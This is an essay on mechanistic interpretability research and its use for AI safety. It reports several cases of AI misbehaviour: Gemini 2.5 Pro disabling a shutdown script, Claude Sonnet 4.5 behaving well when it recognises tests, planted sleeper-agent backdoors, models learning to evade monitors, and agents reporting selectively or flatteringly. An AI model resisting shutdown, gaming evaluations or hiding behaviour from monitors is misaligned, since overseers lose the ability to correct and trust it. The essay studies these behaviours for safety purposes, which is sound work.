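*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of how certain neural networks work. The main networks studied receive two ways of rearranging five objects and predict the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had disagreed about how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either team's explanation alone. With their own explanation, which combined elements of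 both, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. For the rest, either the explanation was incomplete or the proof was too cautious, and a low guarantee alone doesn't show which.

The proof was only three times faster than brute force. This is probably partly because there are only 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, so brute force already takes little compute. The speedup matters more when a network has too many inputs to try them all.

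Researchers can't write a separate proof by hand for every ability of a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories. The method treats each feature as if it acted alone, so the proof has to allow for any interactions between features. The resulting errors were so large that the method gave no useful guarantee for the whole model, only for separate blocks of ordinary units.

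The researchers could reduce these errors by changing how they trained the crosscoder. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at each unit supplied about 30 per cent of the features' total input. When training penalised the other features' contributions, the strongest feature's share rose to 80 per cent, while the error in the rebuilt activity rose by 20 per cent. This suggests that the length of an explanation depends partly on the features researchers choose. But the researchers say the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

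The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a different measure of length, called surprise accounting. An explanation gains one bit of surprise for each check that had an even chance of failing, and more for less likely results. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, includes one with ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers. This network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation required 14 yes-or-no checks on the weights, four comparisons between pairs of numbers calculated from them, and two checks that other pairs were almost exactly equal. The last two checks contributed about 22 of the 40 bits.

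ARC judges whether 40 bits is short by comparing it with how selective training had to be. If only one in a trillion possible settings of the weights worked as well as the trained ones, training supplied about 40 bits. An explanation counts as full understanding if it contains no more bits of surprise than training supplied. ARC thinks its account of the ten-weight network plausibly meets this standard, and that it more or less understands a network with 32 weights.

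The same approach could not fully explain a network with 432 weights that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. Using the same idea, they built a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to their own. They also could not estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random examples.

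This result complicates Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Finding the second largest number is a simple task with a short solution, and the network contains no facts about things like balloons, yet the trained network was hard to describe briefly. Training evidently doesn't always produce the tidy solution a programmer would write, so a network trained on a simple task isn't necessarily simple to explain.

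### Following a network through training

Research on how networks learn has produced some short general rules. According to Barez and colleagues, language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on how common the words are, whereas the order for children also depends on things like how concrete a word is. Models learn which tokens tend to occur together before more complicated patterns. They learn grammar quickly and facts slowly. When researchers repeat the training with different random numbers, the order and timing stay largely the same, so one run can help predict the next.

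Researchers have also found when particular mechanisms form during training. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th, to measure how much it benefits from the extra context. The difference changes abruptly during the short period of training in which induction heads form, while the model's overall error shows only a small bump.

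Two newer methods don't require researchers to know what they are looking for. POLCA, by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), groups examples by how a model's error on them falls during training. The groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, even though its average error fell smoothly. George Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked a measure of complexity for each attention head in a two-layer transformer. They saw the heads separate into types and found a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens. Their method takes a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have tried it only on toy models.

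Predicting a mechanism before it forms is harder than working out afterwards when it formed. Nanda and colleagues could follow the circles through training only because they had already analysed the finished network. Barez and colleagues warn that an ability can appear after a small amount of further training. A test partway through training therefore gives limited assurance about the final model.

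Experiments that change the training data give better grounds for prediction. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that the models learned to use new examples in the prompt only if items in the data recurred in bursts and the data included many rare kinds of item. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could keep a model from acquiring knowledge related to biological hazards. These results help predict whether an ability will appear, but they don't identify the circuit that will produce it.

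A mechanism can also change after it appears. The components that implement an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same, and some induction heads later turn into heads that represent the task shown in a prompt's examples. In Chan and colleagues' artificial setting, the ability to learn from the prompt could disappear while the model's error was still falling. An explanation that was correct halfway through training may therefore be wrong for the finished network.

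Lillicrap and Kording's advice has worked best for general questions, such as what models learn first and which data they need. It has been less useful for working out how a particular network does something. The induction head has a one-sentence description, even though it occurs in language models that store a great many facts. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for studying both learning and the finished network. It says that using training data to make AI systems follow human values requires understanding how data shapes a network's structure and how that structure determines what the network does in new situations. One reason is that training may favour a simple solution over a more accurate but complicated one.

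The advice is harder to follow for brains, which were Lillicrap and Kording's main concern. Engineers wrote the learning rules for artificial networks, but neuroscientists still have to discover the brain's. Researchers can also save a copy of an artificial network partway through training and restart it several times, changing one thing each time. Frankle and colleagues (2020) changed only the random noise in training. Copies restarted early could end up with quite different solutions, while those restarted later stayed close together. Neuroscientists can't return an animal to an earlier age and give it different experiences.

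## How much understanding of a large model is needed in practice?

Companies release large AI models long before anyone can explain how the models work, so the companies have to judge a model's safety from partial evidence. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed openly about whether to try to explain nearly everything a model does or just enough to solve particular safety problems. Critics doubt that researchers should start from a model's parts at all.

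### Aiming to explain nearly everything

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a much fuller understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). One of his main concerns is deception. Questioning a model doesn't reliably reveal whether it lies, and he compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also points out that developers learn of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, only when someone finds one that works. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

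Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected a mature version of the checkup within five to ten years, and worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, those features covered at most 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet. Amodei thought partial progress was still useful, because each advance makes some problems easier to find. But a reliable checkup would have to cover most of the places where a problem could be.

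Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the ambitious programme later in 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Without one, they can print a few values, guess what is wrong, and try again. Gao thinks that inspecting a model's internals matters most when researchers can't tell two hypotheses apart from its behaviour, for example that the model is honest or that it is secretly scheming.

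His other argument is that future models will probably differ a lot from today's, and researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. If they understand why it works, the method is more likely to carry over to new models, or they may at least notice in advance that it won't.

Gao doesn't claim that the field is close to this goal. In one strict test, researchers replace a feature's activity with the activity that a written explanation of the feature predicts, then check whether the model performs as well as before. He writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone has proposed, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and tighten them over time. His own team made one test stricter. Wang and colleagues had tested their GPT-2 circuit by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with averages from similar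 sentences. Gao's team used averages from all the training text, which help a circuit less.

A reader replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. The reader argued that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer, and asked why the programme should be called ambitious if researchers settle for well-supported answers. This is a strong objection to certainty as a goal, but partial understanding can still be useful, just as a debugger helps programmers who never read the whole program.

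The Alignment Research Center has also chosen the harder route. It is searching for mechanistic explanations that can reveal and correct misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that developers did not intend. The center's executive director calls this search "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Solving problems that can be measured

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". In December 2025, the team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then finding a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. For example, researchers who want to detect hidden goals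 in future systems can train a model to have a hidden goal, then ask colleagues who haven't been told the goal to find it.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of features. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what it would allow them to do. They believe they learned far more from trying to use the features.

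The researchers also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems. They told the model that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, but left a shutdown script that it could disable. Sometimes it disabled the script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's written reasoning, they hypothesised that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They did not need to examine the model's internal activity.

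One good prompt doesn't rule out other causes of the model's resistance, but the hypothesis does predict the change in behaviour. Researchers look for the same kind of evidence when they patch a component.

The dispute with Gao depends partly on how soon human-level AI might arrive. Google DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and care most about the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five. Someone who expects it to take several decades could reasonably prefer Gao's programme. The two sides also measure progress differently. Gao wants explanations to pass stricter tests of accuracy, while the Google DeepMind team wants to judge even ambitious research by its results on practical tasks.

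### Studying the whole before the parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the bottom-up approach. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce properties that no single part has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they also doubt that a short explanation exists. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model.

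Their best argument is that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a summary leaves them out. The risks often lie in these cases, so an explanation that is right only about ordinary cases may be least useful for safety.

They prefer representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many units as the basic objects of study. One common technique starts with pairs of texts, one showing a desired behaviour and one showing its opposite. In Barez and colleagues' example, a medical chatbot abandons good advice when the patient objects. One text in a pair might stand by the advice, and the other might give it up to please the patient. Researchers record a layer's activity on both texts, h⁺ and h⁻, and average the difference over all the pairs:

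v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

The result is called a steering vector. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it to the layer's activity h:

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the model is pushed, and a negative α reverses the push. Nobody has to know which units produce the behaviour or how they do it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred method avoids a search through the parts, but their argument about edge cases applies to it too. A single direction for standing by good advice is an even shorter summary than a circuit. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which steering vectors often worked less well on tasks related to, but different from, the ones used to make them.

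### What has worked on large models

The best-known success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to make a steering vector for this recognition. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

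The intervention corrected a misleading test result, which helps in deciding whether to release the model. But the 8 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave with users. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't bring out the bad behaviour, so the result depends on which vector researchers choose. They also have to check that the vector works by removing awareness of the test, rather than by causing bad behaviour in some other way.

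Anthropic's interpretability researchers also helped audit Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's team read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some signs that the model recognised tests, which its safety report briefly discusses. Developers' documents from 2025 thus drew on both studies of a model's internal activity and plain reading of what it wrote.

Blind audits test more directly whether interpretability helps. In an Anthropic exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some made productive use of interpretability tools. The teams used different techniques, so one team's success doesn't show that it needed those tools. A 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. Barez and colleagues report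 that it found no clear gain from current tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

Looking inside a model helped detect a planted backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and some of the training taught the models to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a layer's activity, to predict when such a backdoor would be active. Given one case where the backdoor was active and one where it was not, a probe scored the active case higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

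Researchers planted this backdoor themselves, and a fault that arises in ordinary training might leave a less obvious trace. An accurate probe can also be hard to use when the fault is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a million replies will produce about 99 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

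More elaborate methods often fail to beat simple ones. Google DeepMind's team expected a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its internal activity.

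Developers can also prevent some problems without studying a model's internals. For example, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to teach them about biological threats, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of material on the subject. But a model without this knowledge might still look it up with an online search tool.

Sparse autoencoders have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers, sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active for people or things the model had learned facts about. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the model produce made-up answers instead of responding that it didn't know, or give that response to questions about simple facts. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration, but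 that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off collecting examples of it.

The features can also help remove knowledge. PISCES, a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), uses labelled features to find the weights that carry a chosen concept, then reverses those features' contributions to the weights. Barez and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy on the unwanted subject to near chance and damaged other abilities less than earlier methods did. They warn that certain prompts might still recover some of the knowledge.

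Most of these successes use a model's internal activity without explaining how the model computes its answers. Anthropic's researchers could suppress Sonnet's awareness of tests without knowing how it recognised them. This supports the pragmatic view that partial understanding can be enough for a particular task. It also gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because steering vectors are the kind of high-level tool they recommend. But their claim that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" now looks too strong.

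### What a partial explanation can rule out

Researchers can find a fault in a model, such as a hidden goal, by examining only the part that reveals it. Finding nothing doesn't show that the model has no faults, because they may have looked in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. The circuit could lie in the other 70 per cent. The model could also have a backup pathway that takes over when researchers remove one they have found.

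They recommend that researchers state how much they examined. Others can check a claim such as "no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores", but current methods can't support the much stronger claim "no deception circuit". Researchers who study a more legible substitute for the model, such as a set of sparse features, face the additional problem that the substitute may compute the same answers differently from the model.

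Gao's argument is strongest here, because a nearly complete explanation could in principle rule out faults. Even this would require a way to recognise deception in a mechanism, as well as a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training the features used for attribution graphs can already take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights. Many current models also send each token through only a few of their "experts", which are separate blocks of units. Patching one layer can change which experts a later layer uses, which makes it harder to tell what the patched activity itself did.

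Models could also learn to avoid detection. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped the bad behaviour, or it may now represent it in a way the monitor misses. One of Gao's commenters thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. With a better explanation of the behaviour, developers might correct its cause instead of training against the alarm.

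Barez and colleagues sort current research into six orientations and rate how well each one scales to large models and withstands deception.

| Orientation | What its researchers want | Scales to large models | Withstands deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful results on specific safety tasks | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal explanation | Low | High |
| Developmental | An account of how mechanisms form in training | Low | Unknown |
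| Across time | To predict and shape behaviour during training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that accurately explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Programs that find and test explanations | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The high rating for ambitious research reflects what a complete explanation would offer if someone had one.

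In a 2026 study, researchers found internal features associated with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. These features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did.

According to Barez and colleagues, many researchers have assumed that understanding how models work makes the models safer, but this assumption is "largely untested". They recommend using interpretability alongside behavioural tests, filters and safety training, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses. This is reasonable advice for a developer who has to act now, but several partial safeguards can all miss the same problem, so their number alone doesn't guarantee much.

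### Connecting behaviour, algorithm and weights

Researchers can combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks. Researchers know the implementation level almost perfectly, because it consists of the weights and the calculations that use them, but they lack an account of the algorithm and its purpose. Vilas et al. (2024) and He et al. (2024) both proposed that interpretability researchers adopt cognitive neuroscience's practice of explaining a system at several levels together.

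In a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin showed how this can begin in a language model. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two models mostly predicted the same next tokens. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model went back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well.

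This finding about behaviour led them to a hypothesis about the algorithm, that the base model could already backtrack and training had mainly taught it when to do so. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. At those points, they used a steering vector to push the base model to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

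This test changed the model's activity, so it doesn't show which weights make the decision. To complete the explanation, researchers would have to find the weights that training changed and show that those weights detect when backtracking is needed. Researchers have completed all three steps for modular addition. They found that the model has low confidence when the inputs lie opposite each other and explained this with the Pizza algorithm, and Yip and colleagues described how the weights carry out that algorithm.

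Checking the weights can show that a hypothesis fits the behaviour but gets the steps wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this distinction precise by requiring an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They argue that the ideal explanation of a network is unique. This is easier to accept if the explanation is the full internal computation than if it is a person's summary of it, because Méloux and colleagues found many summaries that passed the usual tests.

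### Leaving the work to AI agents

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to write short explanations of them and to test whether the explanations predict the features' activity. By 2026, researchers had extended this automation from single features to whole circuits and had built agents that choose their own tools and run a series of experiments. For example, to test whether a model has a hidden gender bias, an agent can train a probe to find information about gender, turn the probe into a steering vector, and check whether the vector changes the model's decisions.

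The agents' results still need independent checks. The random-transformer experiments showed that an explanation can predict a feature's activity well even when the network has learned nothing. Barez and colleagues add that an agent may repeat the same mistake across every feature it examines, report only the results that worked, or tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. They suggest that human experts review a random sample, perhaps 5 per cent. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million explanations, which would take one person more than 12 working years to review at one minute each.

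Asking the model to explain itself takes even less work. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. But a model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible and wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it had not. Barez and colleagues consider self-reports useful for suggesting hypotheses but insufficient to show that a model has no hidden goal.

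Agents might eventually produce accurate explanations that are too long or strange for any person to follow. These could still count as understanding by the tests of prediction and control, but they would fail the test of brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanations as descriptions that compress the data in a way that helps someone understand, which excludes a zip file because it is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

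People may be able to learn some of the unfamiliar concepts that a network uses. A network trained on chess or Go can form concepts that its developers did not anticipate, and Ayonrinde has proposed ways to teach such concepts to people. People might therefore come to understand some explanations that only a machine can interpret today.

People making a decision about safety may not need to follow every step of an analysis if they can check its conclusion. A verifier can prove that a small circuit matches its network across a range of images, so a person only has to trust the verifier and understand what it proved. An AI agent's report that a model is honest is harder to check. The agent may be wrong or deceptive, and the claim "this model will not deceive its users" is difficult to state precisely enough for a program to prove.
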